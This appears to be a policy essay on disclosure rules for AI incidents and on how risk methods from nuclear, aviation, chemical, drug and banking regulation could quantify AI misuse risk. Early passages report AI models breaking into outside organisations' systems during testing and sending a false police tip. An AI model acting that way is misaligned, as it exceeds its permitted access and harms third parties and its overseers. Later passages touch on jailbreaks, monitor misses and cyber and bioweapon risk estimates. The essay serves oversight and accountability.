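Almost everything the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that probably had no clear legal duty to publish it. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-ins or the false tip, because nobody died or was injured. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models in testing. Australia plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

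American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, which they use to report important news between their regular reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, which took effect in December 2023, a company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. It must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the material effects on the company. The rule did not apply to Anthropic, which was still private when the break-ins happened, or to OpenAI, which is still private.

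The rule would probably not have required a report even if both companies had been listed. It covers incidents that endanger the filer's own systems or the information on them, and only if they are material to the filer's investors. When a company's model breaks into someone else's system, the victim has the cybersecurity incident. Suppose that in 2027 a Claude model exposed patients' records at a listed hospital chain, and the cleanup and lawsuits cost $50 million. The hospital chain would have to report the incident if it was material to the chain's investors, but the rule would probably not require a report from Anthropic, even if Anthropic were listed.

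- For a hospital chain worth $1 billion, that is 5% of its value.
- For Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion, it is about 0.003%.

The hospital chain would probably have to file a report. Anthropic would not, unless the incident compromised its own systems or data and mattered to its shareholders. Anthropic's other disclosure duties might apply if the incident led to a major lawsuit or made an earlier statement misleading. The hospital chain's four days to report would start only after it had discovered the break-in and judged it material. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion, so without Anthropic's call they would not have known there was anything to report.

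This is reasonable for a rule meant to protect investors from losses they don't know about, but it does little for patients, who rely on privacy and safety laws for protection.

### Where the time went

Most of the delay in these cases came before the company knew about the incident.

| Incident | Until the company found it | From then until it told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | at least 85 days | 3 days |
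| Medicare breach | at most 54 days | at least 29 days |
| False police tip | more than 60 days | at most about 19 days |

A strict notification deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have made no difference to those victims of the first three break-ins whom Anthropic reached. It would have given Services Australia at least 26 more days' warning, and the Philadelphia police at most about two more weeks. Deadlines are therefore worth having, particularly for a company that records a breach and then waits a month to report it, but faster detection would have helped more.

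The same pattern appeared in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors were using its models, including Mythos Preview, without permission. Mythos Preview was running without the safeguard that blocks dangerous biology requests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning this, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks.

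Deadlines that start at discovery can also reward companies for not looking. Anthropic found its fourth break-in by going back through its records, and the finding brought it bad publicity. A developer that had never searched would have had nothing to report and might have looked safer. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring every large developer to search its records regularly and to publish how much it searched and the typical delay between an incident and its discovery.

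## What the rules of other hazardous industries would demand

A regulator that wanted better disclosures from AI developers could borrow rules from industries that already have to quantify their risks and let outsiders check the numbers. The banking rules below come from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, and the others are American.

| Industry | Number | Outside check |
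|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | expected frequency of damage to the reactor core | the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the calculation |
| Aircraft | probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour | the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design |
| Chemical plants | reach of the worst possible release, and a list of past accidents | the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can inspect the plant and audit its plan |
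| Medicines | share of trial patients harmed, compared with a control group | the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analyses the trial data |
| Banks | a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100 | supervisors compare it with a year of actual results |

### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps they know more about and then combines the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first to do this on a large scale. The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. A fault tree starts with a failure,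 such as the loss of all emergency power, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

For example, suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start and keep the cooling pumps running. If both fail, batteries give the staff a few hours to restore power. With invented numbers:

- the grid connection fails: 0.05 times a year
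- the first generator fails: 0.02
- the second generator fails: 0.02
- the staff don't restore power in time: 0.1

Multiplying these gives 0.000002 a year, or one meltdown in 500,000 years. An NRC policy paper gives a goal of at most one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, so this sequence would account for only 2% of the accident frequency that goal allows.

The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one grid failure in a hundred came from a flood that also ruined the generators and batteries, floods alone would cause a meltdown 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. That rate is 250 times the first estimate and five times the NRC's goal, even though the first calculation used the right failure rate for each generator.

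Something similar happened at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted. Critics argued that the industry's estimates had been far too low. By then, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and five cores had melted in the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one melted core per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the rate the NRC's goal allows.

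The historical average is a useful check, but it combines very different reactors, and three of the five meltdowns had the same cause. It also doesn't show an operator what to fix, whereas an event tree that included floods would have shown the value of moving the generators uphill. *NUREG-2201* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC staff report, responds to doubts raised by accidents such as Fukushima and still calls probabilistic risk assessment an important tool for making decisions.

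Years before Fukushima, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that plant owners' risk assessments covered only the reactor core and ignored the pools of used fuel. It also objected that the NRC required these assessments without setting minimum standards for them. The NRC has since endorsed an engineering standard that covers external hazards as well as failures inside the plant, according to its *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*. NRC staff also review the risk assessment for each new reactor design. Operators must submit a safety analysis and report significant events, and the NRC publishes much of this material, so outsiders can look for scenarios that others missed.

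### One in a billion flight hours

Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit comes from the aim of having fewer than one accident caused by an aircraft's own systems per 10 million flight hours. The calculation assumed that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, so each was allowed a hundredth of the total.

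No manufacturer could confirm this by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each in the air for 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability from tests and records of the parts, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* gives guidance on justifying the assumptions and data.

Aviation regulators also describe likelihood in words, but they define them by how often a failure may happen, which Anthropic does not do for "very low". Under the US regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a "remote" failure is one that a given aeroplane will probably never have, but that may happen several times across all aeroplanes of its type. In Europe, an "extremely improbable" failure should not happen even once in the lifetime of all aeroplanes of one type, and each term has a matching range of probabilities, according to the aviation training company Sassofia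 (2024).

The regulators are also strict about barriers that could fail together. In a proposed rule, the FAA defined a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Under that approach, the two diesel generators in the nuclear example would count as one until the operator showed that nothing could disable both. Counting them as one would raise the estimate 50-fold, to 0.0001 a year.

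A developer could not simply copy aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, because AI models run for far more hours than aircraft fly. If people used a chatbot for 100 million hours a day, that limit would allow a catastrophe every ten days. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit per year might suit AI companies better, although a plot to build a biological weapon could take longer than a year.

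### Worst cases at chemical plants

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) require a chemical plant that holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances to analyse its worst possible release. The plant must work out how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could cause serious harm, and how many people live within that distance. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the disaster is. It may take account of passive barriers, such as a wall around a tank, but must assume that active ones, such as shut-off valves, don't work. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is to test a model with its safeguards switched off and estimate the damage someone could do with it.

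The plant must also list its accidents over the past five years. The list covers releases that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage, and those that only made neighbours evacuate or stay indoors, according to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Five-year accident history* (2022). For each one, the company gives the date, the duration, the chemical and the estimated quantity. California's SB 53 mostly requires AI developers to report an incident only once someone has been hurt, so the chemical rule covers more incidents that serve as warnings. But the EPA's *Five-Year Accident History for Non-Gas Releases* defines an accidental release as an emission into the air, so a spill that only polluted a river would not count.

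In 1999, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case analyses because they could help a terrorist choose a target. People can read the analyses for a limited number of plants each month in official reading rooms, where they can take notes but not make copies. The restriction does not cover the accident histories.

When AI companies redact a risk report, they could follow this precedent by withholding technical details but publishing the size of the worst case and the number of past incidents. People who might be harmed have good reason to want those figures.

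### Rates in drug trials and misses at banks

When a company tests a medicine, it compares how often patients taking it are harmed with how often patients in a control group are. If 12 of 1,000 patients on the drug had liver damage, compared with 4 of 1,000 on a placebo, the drug probably harmed about 8 in 1,000. If none of 3,000 patients had a certain reaction, its true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a reaction that common would show up at least once in about 95% of such trials. FDA reviewers can repeat the company's analysis, and the company must keep reporting serious reactions after the drug goes on sale.

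Anthropic has already published enough to calculate a rate like this. Its July review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 47,000. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Anthropic did not give the rate among runs with a working internet connection, which would be more useful and probably much higher.

Banks have to show that their forecasts work. A bank that uses its own model to decide how much capital it needs must estimate a loss so large that it should exceed it on only 1 trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model would have two or three misses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the consequences:

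| Misses in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00, or the supervisor may ban the model |

A bank with ten misses may therefore need a third more capital for the same trades. The penalty starts small because an accurate model still has about an 11% chance of five or more misses in a year. A model whose true miss rate is 3% has only about a 13% chance of avoiding a penalty.

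If a bank cannot produce the figures for a day, the Basel Committee counts that day as a miss. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that could not tell whether its monitoring had worked on a given day would have to report that the monitoring had failed, so it would gain nothing by not checking.

### One warning, rewritten five ways

An AI company might tell investors, "Criminals may misuse our models for cyberattacks, and our safeguards may not stop them." Each set of rules would require a different version of this statement. All the figures in the table are invented.

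| Rules | Rewritten warning | Data the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | "We expect our model to contribute to an attack causing over $1 billion in damage about once in 200 years (plausible range: 20 to 2,000 years). Stolen accounts add most to the risk because they get attackers past two safeguards at once." | number of attempts; how often each safeguard fails after the previous one has failed |
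| Aircraft | "No single failure can disable both our classifiers and our account monitoring. We calculate that both miss the same attack less than once in 10 million hours of use." | everything the two safeguards have in common; tests of both together; hours of use |
| Chemical plants | "Without safeguards, our model could help one person shut down hospitals serving 2 million people for a week. We list our 14 serious misuse cases of the past five years below." | tests without safeguards; estimates of damage; a full record of incidents |
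| Medicines | "In a trial with 400 volunteers, 30% of those using our model completed a simulated attack, compared with 12% of those using other tools." | a controlled trial; reports of harm after release |
| Banks | "Every day we forecast a number of successful attacks on our safeguards that we should exceed on 1 day in 100. We exceeded it on 7 of the past 250 days." | forecasts made in advance; daily counts of successful attacks |

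An outsider could show that any of the rewritten warnings was wrong, which is almost impossible with the original. Some are harder to write than others. The chemical version requires no probabilities, and the drug version mainly requires money and volunteers. The bank version is harder because a company doesn't notice every successful attack, but an outside team could solve this by staging a fixed number of attacks each day and counting how many succeeded.

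The nuclear version would be the most useful because only it estimates how often a catastrophe would happen, but it would also be the least certain. A sensible regulator would probably require the chemical and drug versions first and use the results to improve the nuclear one.

### How much risk is too much

A frequency is more useful when there is a limit to compare it with, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. The capability thresholds in today's safety frameworks refer only to what a model can do, which is easier to test but doesn't specify how much harm would follow.

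Risk thresholds have two main advantages. A company can use the same unit for hacking and biological weapons, which lets it spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. It also has to decide what is acceptable before it knows the result, when it has less reason to rationalise. The main disadvantage is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

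Other industries set different limits on risk, so their rules don't give AI companies an exact number to follow. The highest acceptable frequency for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. But Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk from AI, roughly 1% a year, is 10,000 times as high as even the most lenient of these limits, and extinction would kill millions of times as many people.

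Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, a company must typically keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have to adopt a safeguard that saved society twice what it cost, even if its shareholders lost money on it.

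### Estimates for cyberattacks

Researchers have started to build the risk models that such limits would need. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiplied four things:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

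They broke an attack's chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and estimated the chance of each step assuming the previous one had worked. This avoids some of the error in the simple generator calculation. They first estimated the damage without AI, then estimated how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from a hacking test.

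Nine cybersecurity experts answered that question for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range, then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. This took so long that the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other kinds of attack.

According to the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The apparent decrease in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, may not be real. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages.

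The choice of experts made a large difference. In the ransomware case, where both groups gave estimates, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some comparisons more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had ignored the no-AI figure. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that critics could identify the step they disagreed with.

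Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses if any developer could connect to it. The figure is illustrative because they chose many of the inputs themselves. It is also proportional to the world's losses without AI, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added losses run from about $14 billion to $136 billion a year.

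The estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, and defenders already use AI widely against these. If their AI prevented three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The total is therefore very uncertain, but every version of it is far above $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues use that figure as a reference point, although California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident and theirs to a whole year. By their central estimate, a company's safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm to bring it below $1 billion. An auditor could check a claim like that with data on:

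- how often identity checks approve a false identity
- how often jailbreaks work
- how often misuse gets past monitoring
- how often criminals take over approved accounts
- how well the company protects the model itself from theft

Most of these are rates a company could measure within months, and they would be useful even without agreement on the dollar total.

### Estimates for biological weapons

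Researchers disagree about whether to quantify the risk from biological weapons. The GovAI report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with experts' judgements. It estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The report puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the increase of 0.85 percentage points shows that the estimate assumes about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which readers can dispute.

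The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 successful generalist forecasters about the wider danger of any human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. On one such test, the best models already score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts, according to Anterola and colleagues.

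Anterola and colleagues nevertheless decline to give a number for biology. In their view, nobody has observed how many people would try a sophisticated attack, how often they would succeed or how many people would die, so no data can correct a wrong guess. There is also little evidence on how much models help. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a written protocol as people without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set its warning level at 2 times. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful, but the trials were so small that all these differences could be noise.

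Besides making a plan, an attacker has to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and spread the result. Once a model has made planning almost certain to succeed, even better plans hardly raise the overall risk, but a model that guides people through the laboratory work could raise it a lot. Publishing a separate estimate for each stage would therefore be more informative than publishing a single total, provided the company kept the technical details secret.

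The GovAI report and the forecasters have the better argument about whether to publish a total. Governments and companies already have to decide how much to spend on preventing such attacks, and they need at least a rough guess to do so sensibly. But Anterola and colleagues are right that a regulator should not block or approve a model based on these numbers alone.

### Objections to numbers

Engineers can estimate the risk of a catastrophe before one has happened. The most common objection is that AI has no history of catastrophes to learn from, a point *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes about the loss of control over AI. The Reactor Safety Study, however, appeared four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and its engineers relied on what they knew about pumps, valves and operators. AI developers can similarly measure how often their monitors miss an alert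 or a jailbreak works.

Near misses also help a company estimate its risk of a serious accident. If every safeguard but the last failed on 40 occasions in a year, and the last one works 99% of the time, the company should expect 0.4 serious accidents a year, even if it has never had one.

Some steps have no such data, including the chance that a model has dangerous goals nobody has noticed. For these, a company can only ask experts, who are hard to recruit and often disagree. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven of the twenty invited specialists answered every question. A company could still publish the range of answers and explain what the experts disagreed about.

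Intelligent attackers are a more serious problem because, unlike equipment, they look for weaknesses. Aviation rules partly avoid this problem by leaving sabotage out of the outside events that a safety analysis must consider (Sassofia, 2023). An attacker with a 30% chance of succeeding through phishing and a 20% chance through a software flaw has a 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% chance of succeeding by trying both, if the two are independent. If the company blocks phishing, attackers will put more effort into finding software flaws, so the safeguard may reduce the risk by less than past data suggest. A company can deal with some of this by hiring skilled testers to attack all its safeguards at once, and by stating how much time and money the testers had.

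AI also changes faster than a nuclear plant. When Murray and colleagues ran their calculations in October 2025, the best model they considered solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of their two hacking tests. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues described that test as saturated, with a score of about 93%. Such rapid change is a reason to update the numbers often rather than leave them out. Banks recalculate their estimates every trading day, and a developer could recalculate its own with each major release. A verbal rating such as "very low" goes out of date just as quickly, and readers are less likely to notice.

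Many people worry most about false precision. A figure such as 0.37% can look scientific when someone has more or less made it up, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily help. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form 10 pairs that could be related, that ten inputs form 45, and that most current models assume the inputs are independent.

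The best remedy is to publish ranges and the assumptions behind them. A range of 0.01% to 2% a year may look embarrassingly wide, but a company that writes "very low" may be just as uncertain without disclosing it. The EU's Code of Practice accepts estimates in words, but the AI Office could start by asking for ranges.

A dishonest company could also choose inputs that produce a low risk estimate, much as BP gave investors an oil-flow estimate far below some of its own data. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, which makes it harder for any one of them to manipulate the total. Regulators could add a penalty like the one for banks, based on outside tests of individual steps. If a company assumed that 1% of attacks would get past its safeguards but testers got past them 10% of the time, it would have to multiply its risk estimate by ten.
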